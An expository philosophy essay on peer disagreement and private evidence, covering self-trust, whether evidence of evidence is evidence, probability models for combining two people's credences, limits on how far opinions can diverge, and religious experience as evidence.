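Linda Zagzebski, another defender of self-trust, describes disagreement as a conflict within self-trust. I trust my opinion about free will, but I also trust the judgement that led me to admire my opponent. If I dismissed her without a thought, I would be distrusting myself as a judge of people. Zagzebski thinks I should reflect conscientiously and then go with whatever I trust most. This seems an accurate description of what conscientious people do, and it removes the suggestion that giving way is a betrayal of oneself. Self-trust also doesn't favour either side in advance, because I will sometimes find that I trust my opponent more than I trust my argument.

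Robert Pasnau, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who appeal to self-trust, concedes more to the equal weight view than the others do. He assumes that the view is right about what the evidence supports in many disputes. But he thinks trusting oneself has a value of its own, whether or not it leads to the truth, and that this value can make it acceptable to keep a belief that strict rationality would have us give up.

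Pasnau imagines Mike, who thinks it wrong to tax the rich to help the poor, and Elinor, who thinks it one of the most important things a government can do. Each knows the other's reasons and considers the other about equally intelligent and well informed. If Elinor came to feel the force of Mike's reasons, she could suspend judgement and still be trusting herself. But if his reasons don't move her, suspending judgement would mean giving up her view because of considerations she can't appreciate. Pasnau thinks nobody should blame her for refusing, though he wouldn't blame her for suspending judgement either.

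Pasnau doesn't allow this in every dispute. Two skiers in avalanche country are testing the snow and find hard layers between softer ones. One remembers from their safety class that this means danger, and the other remembers that it means the snow is stable. Pasnau thinks they should suspend judgement and probably turn back. (Hard layers between soft ones are in fact a warning sign.) He thinks their case differs from Mike's because neither skier's sense of who they are depends on having remembered the class correctly, whereas Mike has held his political views for years and prides himself on his knowledge of politics. He doesn't think the stakes explain the difference, since he would say the same if the skiers were arguing about how much sugar goes into a cupcake.

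This explains very well why people can easily give way about a recipe but find it painful to give up a political conviction. But it can't help Elinor find out whether she is right. A view isn't more likely to be true because it is central to someone's identity, and that centrality is a fairly good reason to suspect bias.

Pasnau also has to explain how Elinor can believe something while thinking it only 50% likely. He answers that she doesn't think this, but merely recognises that 50% would be the right figure if she cared only about following the evidence. That state of mind may be tolerable in someone arguing at dinner, but it would be much less tolerable in a doctor whose patient wanted to know the odds.

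### Novices, experts and other people like me

Defenders of conciliation object that an appeal to self-trust would justify too much. If I may favour my own judgement because I can't step outside it, a novice may do the same when an expert contradicts her, since she can't step outside hers either. Yet nearly everyone thinks that a patient who has spent an evening reading about her symptoms should at least move towards the cardiologist's opinion, and perhaps simply accept it.

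A defender of self-trust can say that the patient does trust herself, and that her own judgement is that cardiologists know more about hearts. She has reasons for thinking so that don't require her to understand cardiology. Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence by which a novice can recognise an expert:

- the arguments that rival experts give for their views and against each other's
- how many other apparent experts agree
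- what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, including the credentials they award
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

This is a good answer, but it makes self-trust irrelevant to the outcome. The patient defers because her evidence suggests the cardiologist is better placed to judge. By the same reasoning, if her evidence suggested that someone was equally well placed, she should give his opinion equal weight.

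Another answer is that self-trust gives my opinion a limited bonus, which an expert's advantage can outweigh. If the bonus doubles the odds in my favour, then against a peer my odds would be 2 to 1, and I would be 67% confident. Against an expert who is right nine times as often as I am when we disagree, my odds would be 2 to 9, and I would be only 18% confident. So the novice case is no objection to a limited bonus.

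Elga's horse race example is an objection to giving my own judgment extra weight when I disagree with an equal. After enough disagreements, any fixed amount of extra weight would lead me to think myself the better judge without having checked a single result.

Self-trust may oblige me to trust other people. I rely on my faculties without proof that they are reliable. Other people have much the same faculties, with much the same origins, and I learned most of what I believe from them. If I treat my own faculties as reliable, it would be arbitrary to give theirs no weight until they are proven reliable. Foley developed a version of this argument himself.

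Foley thinks, though, that this default reason for trusting someone lapses when she disagrees with me, unless I have special reason to think she is better placed. This exception is suspiciously convenient, and it conflicts with the argument for Defeat, that a reliable person's word is evidence whether or not I already have a view. Huemer would reject the default itself, since he thinks that others have to earn my trust (*Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*). But a peer is by definition someone I already rate as highly as myself, so she has earned it.

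### Changing my mind by my own lights

Critics of the first-person argument, including Tomas Bogardus and Gurpreet Rattan, accept that I can't escape my own point of view. They reply that this point of view is fallible and includes my evidence that my opponent is a peer and that she disagrees. When that evidence leads me to lower my confidence, I'm not deferring to a neutral observer.

Wedgwood could answer that I have only inferred the other person's reliability, whereas the disputed claim seems true to me directly. But I often shouldn't ignore what I infer. For example, a pilot who feels that the plane is level but infers from a dial that it isn't should trust the dial.

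Because complete detachment is impossible, I have to decide for myself how much weight any opinion deserves. This doesn't show that my own opinion deserves extra weight, since someone who gives way to a peer decides for herself just as much as someone who stands firm. A football referee's decision is final because somebody has to decide, not because the referee always has the best view. If the ball goes out on the far side of the pitch, a good referee looks at the linesman's flag and then decides for himself.

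## How much a report of unshareable evidence is worth to the person who hears it

If my opponent tells me that she just sees that free will is incompatible with determinism, I can't inspect what she sees, but I know that she reports seeing it. Feldman's objection to private evidence relies on my knowing this and on his principle that evidence of evidence is evidence.

People rely on this principle all the time, although it is false as a universal rule. Eder and Brössel's *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a partner who looks in the fridge and says there is no milk. You believe it without looking, just as you believe a doctor's reading of your X-ray.

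### Whether evidence of evidence is always evidence

The best-known counterexample comes from Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack and John sees which card it is. You learn only that it is black. That doubles the chance that John has seen the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and seeing the ace of spades is conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet you have no more reason than before to think the card is an ace, because the chance is still 1 in 13. Four of the 52 cards are aces, and so are two of the 26 black cards.

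In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche explains what goes wrong. If John didn't see the ace of spades, the chance that the card is one of the other three aces is 3 in 51, or about 5.9%. If he didn't see it and the card is black, the only ace left is the ace of clubs, and the chance is 1 in 25, or 4%. So learning that the card is black makes the ace of spades more likely and the other aces, taken together, less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

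Roche's remedy is a condition called screening off. Let E be what you learn, H the claim, and H* the proposition that the other person has evidence for H. The condition is that

P(H | H* and E) ≥ P(H | H*), and P(H | not-H* and E) ≥ P(H | not-H*).

The condition is that E does not count against the claim H once you know whether the other person has the evidence. If this condition holds, and if E makes H* more likely and H* makes H more likely, then E is evidence for H. The card case violates the second half of the condition, because 1/25 is less than 3/51.

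An ordinary report usually gives you some reason to believe a claim, even if you don't know the evidence behind it. In Roche's example, the head of your department has emailed that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, and you find that a trusted colleague is confident it is at 3:30 today. You don't know why he thinks so, but the time may have changed or the email may have had a typo. His confidence suggests that he has good evidence, and it doesn't count against 3:30 even if he has none. You should therefore take 3:30 more seriously than you did.

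Feldman instead retreated to the principle that if I have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then I have some evidence for it too. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, show that this is true but useless. If I know that a card is black, for example, I can infer that it is either black or an ace, and that statement supports its being an ace. Similar inferences would give me some evidence for almost everything.

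In the later paper *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña argue that what matters is what evidence exists, not who has it. Suppose all the researchers on some question announce that they have found excellent evidence, then die before describing it. Nobody has the evidence any more, but you still have good reason to believe what they concluded. Tal and Comesaña make one exception, for news that undermines the support it reports, such as "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't".

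Eder and Brössel object that Tal and Comesaña's account counts far too much as evidence of evidence. In their example, Elisabeth hears Vincent claim to know that a card is the ace of spades, and Andreas hears nothing. Then both learn that the card is a spade. Only Elisabeth seems to have learned of anyone's evidence that it is an ace, but the account implies that Andreas has too. Eder and Brössel would reserve the phrase for evidence about what some person believes and on what grounds. That suits disagreements, where the evidence of evidence is nearly always something a person has said.

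But even a sincere report can count against what the speaker believes. Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, a reply that borrows Tal and Comesaña's title, returns to the meeting and supposes that you know your colleague's record in detail. You are 85% confident that the meeting is at 3:30, and then you learn that he is highly confident of it. This raises the chance that he has strong evidence from 67% to 90%, and if you knew that he had it, you would be 90% confident yourself. But on Roche's figures, your confidence should fall to 81%.

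This happens because the colleague, on Roche's figures, is highly confident of about 71% of the true claims he considers and about 94% of the false ones, so his confidence in a claim is slight evidence against it. In *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, McCutcheon denies that the case refutes their exact principle, but he refutes it himself with a lottery example. In that example, news about the draw makes it more likely that some true fact strongly supports a claim, while the claim's own probability stays at 1 in 4. Whether or not Roche's case refutes the principle, the hearer needs to know how often the speaker is confident of true claims and how often of false ones.

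### Counting the same evidence twice

Kelly's early paper gives a reason to ignore even a reliable person's opinion. When you list your reasons for a claim, you cite arguments and data, not the fact that you believe it. If I have weighed the same arguments and data and then add your belief as a further reason, I seem to be counting the same evidence twice. Kelly compares this to car insurance, where insurers consider whether a driver is a teenager because teenagers are, on average, more reckless. An insurer who knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drives would be wrong to count his age as well.

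Kelly didn't think the double-counting argument was decisive, and he allowed that when I lack your evidence, your belief can stand in for it. I always lack your private evidence, so the argument is weakest there. If someone who wants to stand firm says that she and her opponent have the same evidence, she can object to double counting, but she has no private evidence to rely on. If she says that each of them has private evidence, his report is her only access to his, so she can't leave it out.

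The hearer can still count some evidence twice. Suppose an atheist says that the arguments for God's existence, taken together, just strike her as failing. A theist who knows those arguments has already weighed most of what lies behind her report. He hasn't yet counted how they strike someone else, which is worth something because he may have misjudged them. Similarly, an insurer who had watched hours of film of the teenager's driving would be right to give his age a little weight, because the insurer might have misjudged the driving.

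### What fixes the value of "I just see it"

Suppose someone tells me that she just sees that a claim is true. To know what this is worth, I need to know how often people like her say it about true claims and how often they say it about false ones. The rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones is the likelihood ratio, and I multiply my odds by it:

new odds = old odds × P(she says it | the claim is true) / P(she says it | the claim is false).

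Suppose, with invented figures, that people like her report seeing that a claim is true for 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The ratio is 1.33, so if my odds were even, they are now 4 to 3, and my confidence rises from 50% to only 57%. If such people make that report for 80% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, the ratio is 8, and my confidence rises to 89%. People in the two groups may sound alike and feel equally sure. Her certainty matters to me only if people that certain are wrong less often.

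How often someone makes such reports also doesn't affect what each one is worth, as long as the ratio is the same. Someone who says "I just see it" about 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones gives me a ratio of 8, and so does someone who says it about 8% of true claims and 1% of false ones. But frequency does affect what I learn when they consider a claim and don't see it. If I start at 50%, my confidence should fall to 18% when the first person doesn't see it, but only to 48% when the second doesn't.

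Like the detectives, a hearer who doesn't know how good the other person's evidence is still can't ignore it, and the formula shows how much weight to give it. Suppose I think your insights are equally likely to be good, occurring for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, or worthless, occurring for 80% of both. On average, you would then report an insight for 80% of true claims and 45% of false ones. That ratio of 1.78 raises my confidence in your claim from 50% to 64%. To ignore your report, I would need to be sure that your insights were worthless, or think they might be worse than worthless, like the confidence of Roche's colleague.

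### What a hearer can check

The best thing to check is the speaker's record on similar questions whose answers are now known. Suppose the nurse with hunches has looked after 200 patients, 40 of whom got worse. She had a bad feeling about 32 of those 40 (80%), but the hearer also needs to know how often she had it about the other 160. If she had it about only 16 of them (10%), then 32 of the 48 patients she worried about, or 67%, got worse. If she had it about 96 of them (60%), then only 25% of the patients she worried about got worse, compared with 20% of all her patients. Colleagues who remember her 32 successes and forget the false alarms will trust her equally in both cases.

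Such track records are scarce on the questions where people most want to rely on insight, like free will, and a track record on related questions may be a poor guide to the disputed one.

A hearer can also consider how readily the speaker claims insight. If she says "I just see it" about every opinion she holds, the words add nothing to whatever evidence her opinion already provides. They are stronger evidence from someone who calls most of her views guesses, including some she would like to be sure of.

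The hearer can then find out whether other people independently report the same insight. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so many weak reports can together be strong evidence. Ten such reports, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise the hearer's confidence from 50% to about 95%.

The number of people who considered the claim and didn't see it matters just as much. With rates of 80% and 60%, people fail to see 20% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so one such failure halves the odds that the claim is true. Two people who see it and one who doesn't would therefore lower a hearer's confidence from 50% to 47%. Reports from people who do see it are no use to her until she knows how many others considered it.

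### Whether private reasons are suspect

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What is Evidence?*, finds it suspicious when someone says that her reasons for a belief are private and can't be passed on. He defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever you want to know about. When light from your untied shoelaces reaches your eyes, you come to believe that they are untied, and if you tell a friend this over the phone, she has evidence about them too. So rational beliefs should spread among honest people who believe each other to be honest. On his view, someone who thinks her belief shouldn't persuade anyone else is in effect admitting that it has no link to the facts, and she should give it up.

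The best answer is that a report of unshareable evidence can still give the hearer much of the support that the evidence gives the person who has it. The friend on the phone has reason to believe the report about the shoelaces without seeing them. Someone with an insight can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that her report should move people, but hold that it should move them less than the insight moves her, because they have to allow for possibilities that she can rule out.

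Suppose people have insights of her kind about 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so her insight has raised her confidence in the claim from 50% to 89%. Her hearer thinks there is a 20% chance that she would claim the insight whatever she saw, out of loyalty or pride, for example. For him, the chance that she would report it is 84% if the claim is true and 28% if it is false. Her report is three times as likely if the claim is true, so his confidence should rise from 50% to 75%. The gap between their confidence levels is due entirely to his doubts about her honesty, and it will close as he comes to trust her.

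Yudkowsky's suspicion is fair when someone claims a much bigger gap, for instance that her insight makes her certain but gives her hearers no reason to change their minds. She would have to explain why an honest report of such a reliable insight gives them no evidence. But failing to convince people isn't suspicious in itself, because a hearer who began at 10% should rise only to 25% on hearing the same report, and so should still think she is probably wrong.

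Anyone who gives this answer must also accept it when she hears such a report. If her report should raise an honest opponent's confidence in her view from 50% to 75%, which triples his odds, then his report of a contrary insight should cut her odds to a third of what they were, unless she has less reason to trust him than he has to trust her.

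## Probability models of two people with private signals

When two people have each reported a private insight, what they should believe next depends on how confident each of them is, what they believed beforehand, and how much of their evidence they share. A simple probability model combines all three.

### One private signal each

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, 50% means 1 to 1, and 20% means 1 to 4. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 9 to 4 mean a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

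Suppose you and I start with the same odds on a claim. Each of us then gets a private signal, which might be an experience, a hunch or the impression that an argument works. The signals are independent given the truth, so whether the claim is true or false, my getting a misleading signal doesn't change your chance of getting one. Each signal multiplies its owner's odds by a likelihood ratio, as a report of an insight does to a hearer's odds.

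Someone who had both signals would multiply the shared odds by both ratios. My odds already include the shared odds and so do yours, so if we simply multiply our odds together, we count the shared odds twice. We therefore divide by them once:

combined odds = my odds × your odds / shared odds.

If you are honest and respond sensibly to your signal, I can work out how strong it was from how much it changed your belief, even if I don't know what the signal was like.

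Say we both start at 50%, my signal takes me to 90%, and yours takes you to 10%. Our signals are equally strong in opposite directions, so the combined odds are 9 × 1/9, or 1 to 1, and we should both go back to 50%. Feldman reached the same conclusion about two people at a window who disagree about whether the dean is in the quad.

If your signal had taken you only to 20%, the combined odds would be 9 × 1/4, or 9 to 4, and we should both be 69% confident. Averaging our figures would give 55%. Signals like mine mislead one time in ten and signals like yours one time in five, so the chance that mine is right and yours is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. When our signals conflict, mine is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. Because my evidence is better, we should both favor my view, but I still have to come down from 90%.

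Two people can also agree and both be wrong to keep their current level of confidence. One in ten patients with certain symptoms has a rare disease. Two doctors each run a different test on the same patient, and each concludes that the disease is as likely as not. Each test raised the odds of disease ninefold, from 1 to 9 to even, so the two tests together raise them to 9 to 1. Once the doctors compare notes, both should be 90% confident that the patient has the disease.

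Finally, suppose we start at 50% and read the same report, which takes us both to 80%. I then get a private signal that takes me to 90%, and you get none. The shared odds are now 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 × 4 / 4, or 9 to 1. I should stay at 90%, and you should move to 90% too, because you have no private evidence to add. But if we had shared no report and had reached 90% and 80% through private signals alone, the combined odds would be 36 to 1, and we should both rise to 97%. So if I am at 90% and you are at 80%, I can't tell whether to stand firm until I know whether your 80% comes from shared or private evidence.

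### Averaging and multiplying

According to Weber, the standard interpretation of the equal weight view is that peers should adopt the average of their credences. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, showed that this conflicts with conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence. Under that rule, when you learn something, your new confidence in a claim should equal your earlier confidence in it on the supposition that what you learned was true.

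In their example, two people have opinions about two claims, p and q:

| | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| only p true | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| only q true | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| neither true | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Suppose they average their opinions and then learn that p is true. Both should now be 59% confident of q (their averaged 32.5% for p and q together, divided by their averaged 55% for p). If they learn that p is true before they average, the first is 33% confident of q and the second 69%, and the average is 51%. They have learned the same things in both cases, so the order shouldn't matter.

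Averaging also reverses the relationship they see between p and q. Beforehand, both thought that learning p would make q less likely, from 40% to 33% for the first person and from 70% to 69% for the second. Afterwards, both think it would make q more likely, from 55% to 59%, though neither had any evidence that it would.

Jehle and Fitelson considered letting peers settle near the average, but in this example at least one of the new credences would have to miss the average by about six percentage points. Supporters of equal weight probably want the peers to agree exactly and to move equally far, but they would have to choose, because exact agreement would require one peer to move further and equal movement may leave a slight disagreement.

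Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) add in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that the result of averaging depends on the order in which you meet people. If you are at 30% and meet someone at 50% and then someone at 80%, repeated averaging takes you to 60%. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end up at 52.5%.

They propose multiplying odds instead, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". With these three people it gives 63% in either order. Upco still gives you and your peer equal weight, since swapping your credences wouldn't change the result. It also treats agreement as evidence. If two friends are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay and not Paraguay, Upco raises them both to 69%, while averaging leaves them at 60%.

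Upco is the odds model for people who start at 50%, since dividing by odds of 1 to 1 changes nothing. The three methods compare as follows:

| Starting point and current opinions | Odds model | Averaging | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 50%, now 90% and 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Start 50%, now 90% and 20% | 69% | 55% | 69% |
| Start 10%, now 50% and 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Start 50%, shared evidence to 80%, now 90% and 80% | 90% | 85% | 97% |

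All three agree about evenly balanced disputes, the kind philosophers discuss most. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that this is why so many people have taken equal weight to mean averaging. They offer Upco as a shortcut for people with independent evidence, so its errors when the evidence is shared aren't surprising.

### When we did not start from the same place

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show how to adjust Upco when two people started from different opinions. I should multiply my odds by yours and divide by the odds you started with, which leaves only the effect of what you have learned since. Suppose you once gave a claim a 20% chance and now give it 60%. Your odds have risen from 1:4 to 3:2, a sixfold increase. If I am at 50%, I should move to odds of 6:1, or about 86%, even though you are only at 60%.

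This method suits private evidence, because people who can't describe their evidence can often say how much it changed their confidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that people commonly explain themselves by saying what they used to think and what they think now. But the method requires that we agree on how likely your evidence was if the claim is true and if it is false, and that our evidence is independent given whether the claim is true.

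If I don't know your starting opinion, I can still multiply our odds, but the result mixes your starting opinion with mine. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be good, since your starting opinion may reflect an insight into the question that I lack.

That possibility makes it hard to apply the model to a dispute like the one about free will. Suppose a philosopher has always found it obvious that free will is incompatible with determinism. If this was just his starting point, we should divide it out, and his conviction gives us no reason to change our minds. If it came from an insight, it is a signal and should count. He may be unable to tell which it was, and we can't work it out from the model's arithmetic.

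### Treating the other person's opinion as data

A more general approach treats your stated confidence as another piece of data and weighs it with the same formula used for a report of an insight. Easwaran and colleagues trace this approach to work by Winkler and Morris in the 1960s and 1970s.

Upco corresponds to particular assumptions about how likely a peer is to state each credence if the claim is true and if it is false. In one of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, I know that my peer rounds his credence to the nearest tenth. I think the chance that he will say 90% is 9 in 55 if the claim is true and 1 in 55 if it is false. If he says 90%, I therefore multiply my odds by nine, which matches his stated odds of 9 to 1.

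People rarely have expectations about what credences a peer would report in various circumstances. If you have just met a professor from the other side of the world, you probably have none. Genest and Schervish raised this difficulty in 1985. The calculations also become unwieldy. Even if two peers round their credences on just two claims to the nearest tenth, there are more than 300,000 possibilities to consider. But if I want to discount an opponent's opinion, I have to say something about these probabilities.

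### Counting an opponent at a discount

A steadfast person can use the odds model and still favour herself by shrinking the other person's likelihood ratio:

new odds = shared odds × my ratio × (your ratio)^w.

The weight w is 1 if I count your signal in full and 0 if I ignore it. Suppose we both started at 50%, and I am now at 90% and you are at 10%. The likelihood ratio for your signal is 1/9. If I count it at half strength, w is 1/2, so I take the square root of 1/9, which is 1/3. My new odds are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, which makes me 75% confident. If you also count my signal at half strength, you end up at 25%, so we are still 50 points apart after telling each other everything we can. To stay at 85%, I would have to count your signal at about a fifth of its strength.

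I can't justify discounting your signal by how strong my own insight is. That strength has already taken me from 50% to 90%, so using it again would count it twice. To stand firm in this model, I need some reason beyond the strength of my private evidence to think that your report is worth less than it seems.

One possible reason is that you are overconfident. If you are right only 75% of the time when you are 90% sure, your "10%" has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the half-strength discount is exactly right. But I may be overconfident too. If I am also right only 75% of the time when I am 90% sure, my ratio falls from 9 to 3 and I should be back at 50%. If I am right 85% of the time, I should be about 65% confident. So I need evidence that you are more overconfident than I am, perhaps from how our past predictions turned out.

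Another possible reason is that I know I am sincere and sober and can't be as sure about you. Suppose I think there is a 5% chance that your answer is empty, meaning you would be equally likely to give it whether the claim was true or false. Your ratio then rises only from 1/9 to about 1/7, and my confidence rises from 50% to 55%. To justify 75% confidence this way, I would have to put that chance at 37.5%, which is surprisingly high for someone I consider my equal.

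The disagreement itself can't be the reason to stand firm. If it were, I would come to think I was the better judge just by counting our disagreements, as in Elga's horse-race example.

### When the signals are connected

The odds model assumes that the two people's signals are independent given the truth. People who read the same books or had the same teachers often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the model implies.

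Pettigrew and Weisberg's work on coins helps show how far multiplying two people's odds can overstate their combined evidence. Suppose you and I each toss the same coin 20 times in private, and each of us gets 15 heads. We both started out treating every possible bias as equally likely, so each of us is now 73% confident that the next toss will land heads. Multiplying our odds would take us to 88%, but someone who had seen all 40 tosses, with 30 heads, would be only 74% confident. Multiplying gives too high a figure because our signals are connected, since both depend on the coin's bias.

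Pettigrew and Weisberg say that the right way to combine two people's probabilities for the next toss of a coin of unknown bias is a slightly adjusted form of averaging. Multiplying their probabilities works if they report their opinions about every possible bias, not just about the next toss. So averaging can be nearly right when two people have learned about the same underlying facts and those facts leave the claim uncertain.

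Peers' opinions can also become connected through conversation. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, you are 80% confident of something, and two peers are each 60% confident. If you use Upco on their original opinions, you reach 90%. But if they have already used it on each other, each is now at 69%, and using it on these new opinions takes you to 95% because you count each peer's original opinion twice.

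In a disagreement, connected mistakes can favour one side, but only if that side is already the better judge. Suppose that out of 100 questions, I get 10 wrong and you get 20 wrong. The table shows how often I am right when we disagree, depending on how many questions we both get wrong:

| Both wrong | Only I am wrong | Only you are wrong | How often I am right when we disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
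| 2 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 78% |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 92% |

If our mistakes are independent, there are about two questions that we both get wrong. If there are nine, you make nearly all my mistakes and many others, so your disagreement should make me slightly more confident than the 90% I started with. A teacher may be in this position with a student who learned the subject from her.

If you and I each get 10 questions wrong, the number that only I get wrong equals the number that only you get wrong, however many mistakes we share. I am therefore right in half of our disagreements, so shared training can't justify giving an equal's opinion less weight than my own.

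### How often two people can be far apart

Private evidence can lead two reasonable people to different opinions, but there is a limit to how often those opinions can be drastically different. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) considers two people who start with the same probabilities and then get different information, which may be related in any way. For any δ below 1/2, the chance that their probabilities for the same event end up at least 1 − δ apart is at most 2δ. So the chance of a gap of 90 percentage points or more is at most 20%.

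If two people are at least 90 points apart, one of them is at 10% or below and the other is at 90% or above, so one of them is at least 90% confident of something false. Someone who responds properly to her evidence is wrong at most 10% of the time when she is that confident. Each of them therefore makes such a mistake at most 10% of the time, so the two are this far apart at most 20% of the time.

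Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, found the exact upper limit on the probability that two people with the same prior but different evidence will give estimates at least 1 − δ apart. The limit is 2δ/(1 + δ), which is about 18% for a gap of 90 points and one in three for a gap of 80 points, such as 90% against 10%.

An example with an ordinary die reaches the limit on how often two people can be 80 percentage points apart. The claim is that the die landed on 1 or 2. Ann learns only whether it landed on 1, and Bob learns only whether it landed on 2. If it landed on 1, Ann is certain that the claim is true, while Bob knows only that it didn't land on 2 and gives the claim a 1 in 5 chance. If it landed on 2, their positions are reversed. They are therefore 80 points apart whenever the claim is true, which is a third of the time, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

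Smaller gaps can be permanent. If one person learns the result of a fair coin toss and the other learns nothing, their probabilities are always 50 percentage points apart. Arieli and Babichenko (2022) note in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* that the average squared gap between two people can't be larger than this. They prove that any even number of people are also most divided on average, by this measure, when half learn the truth and the rest learn nothing.

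The limit can be used to test whether different information alone explains why two colleagues disagree. Suppose they choose 100 unrelated questions, write down how confident they are about each, and turn out to be at least 80 percentage points apart on 60 of them. That is very unlikely if they differ only in their information. They probably started with different prior probabilities, or at least one of them is overconfident, though the test can't show which. They have to choose the questions in advance, because people tend to spend most of their time on questions they disagree about. Van Inwagen's three disputes with Lewis therefore don't show that the two men disagreed strongly more often than the limit allows.

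The limit applies to people who haven't yet compared opinions. As Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement*, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest and rational people who start with the same probabilities must have the same opinion once their opinions are common knowledge (each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on).

Aaronson gives an example of how little discussion under Aumann's conditions resembles ordinary argument. Bob says there is a 5% chance that anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they both meet the conditions, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average. Most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%. If that is all she expects, she must think that he started with a different prior, doesn't believe her or isn't reasoning well.

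Two perfectly rational people can even move apart when they see the same evidence, if their background beliefs differ. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which this happens. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we are both at 50% on some claim when a newspaper reports that it is true. We agree that honest newspapers are right 90% of the time and propaganda sheets 30% of the time, but I am 90% sure that this newspaper is honest, and you think there is only a 20% chance that it is. I should go up to 84%, and you should go down to 42%.

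Freeborn and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before a US Senate committee. The share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, but 73% of Democrats ended up believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The polls fit the model, but they would look much the same if people had just believed whoever was on their side.

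Someone who attributes a disagreement to different priors still has to explain why hers is better. Aaronson asks how she could, since for all she knows her prior was switched with someone else's at birth. She can't cite her private signal, because its likelihood ratio would be the same if she had her opponent's prior.

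## Religious experience

Philosophers first worked out many of their arguments about private evidence while debating religion. According to King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, the general debate about disagreement between equals grew out of a debate about religious disagreement in the 1980s and 1990s. Religion is a natural test because many believers rest part of their case on experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* gives the examples of Theravada Buddhists, who describe insights that come through meditation, and charismatic Christians, who describe bodily sensations that they take as signs of the Holy Spirit. A desperate person might pray for help and at once feel a peace so deep that it seems to come from God. She can tell a friend about it, but she can't show him the depth of the peace, which is what persuaded her.

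Some religious experiences are easier to share. If a man prays for a car and a stranger gives him one the next day, he can tell the whole story, though his friends may not believe it.

### Authority for the mystic alone

The American psychologist and philosopher William James proposed the best-known rule for this kind of evidence in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). In his account, mystical states defy description and seem to reveal truths to the people who have them. He held that people who have well-developed mystical states are entitled to treat them as absolutely authoritative, but that nobody else has a duty to accept their revelations uncritically. He thought a mystic's experience is as direct for her as seeing and hearing are for the rest of us.

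This division seems less fair once a mystic learns about other mystics, who James himself noticed disagree. Mystics of the Indian Vedanta school hold that everything is one, while the great Spanish Catholic mystics did not identify God with the world. A Spanish mystic who hears about Vedanta has not had the Vedanta mystics' experience, so James's rule lets her question it. But she has no good reason to dismiss it entirely, and any weight she gives it counts against her own view. Her experience may still be strong evidence for her, but it can't be absolutely authoritative.

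James also thought that mystical states and the delusions of the insane come from the same region of the mind, so people should test what comes from it against the rest of their experience. A mystic who does this must include other mystics' reports in the test. The rule is therefore stable only for someone who has never heard of a contrary experience.

### Alston's practices

The American philosopher William Alston defended religious experience as evidence in *Perceiving God* (1991). He argued that some people seem to perceive God directly, as good, powerful or loving, and that they form beliefs about God much as people form beliefs about tables. They do this within a practice that a community has developed over centuries, with ways of rejecting false reports. Christians, for example, compare a supposed message from God with scripture and look at its effects on the recipient's life.

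Alston, like Foley, thought that we have to trust some of our faculties without proof. He concluded that it is rational to keep forming beliefs through any socially established practice unless we have enough reason to think it unreliable. We already treat sense perception this way, and he thought it a double standard to refuse to do the same for Christian practice.

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg would grant trust only to ways of forming beliefs that are nearly universal and unavoidable, which religious ones aren't. Alston saw no reason why a way of forming beliefs must be common to all adults to deserve our trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from Alvin Plantinga, that supports Alston. Someone in colonial America feels strongly, though not unavoidably, that slavery is abhorrent, and most people around her disagree. Under Schellenberg's rule, she apparently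 couldn't rationally trust her own judgement, which is hard to accept.

Alston considered rival religions the hardest difficulty for his account. Sense perception has no serious competitor, but Christian practice has several well-established ones, and their main doctrines conflict. He supposed for the sake of argument that nobody has any neutral reason to prefer one. If two people predict the weather by different methods, they can wait and see who was right, so someone who has no evidence that her method is better should stop relying on it. Religions share no such test, so Alston argued that the lack of neutral support counts for less, since a believer would lack it even if her religion were the reliable one.

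William Alston imagined that other cultures saw the physical world differently. Where we see separate objects, for example, they might see a continuous medium that is denser in some places. He thought that if nobody could show which way of seeing was accurate, we should keep our own, which guides us well. He concluded that Christians may do the same, although he admitted that religious diversity weakens their justification.

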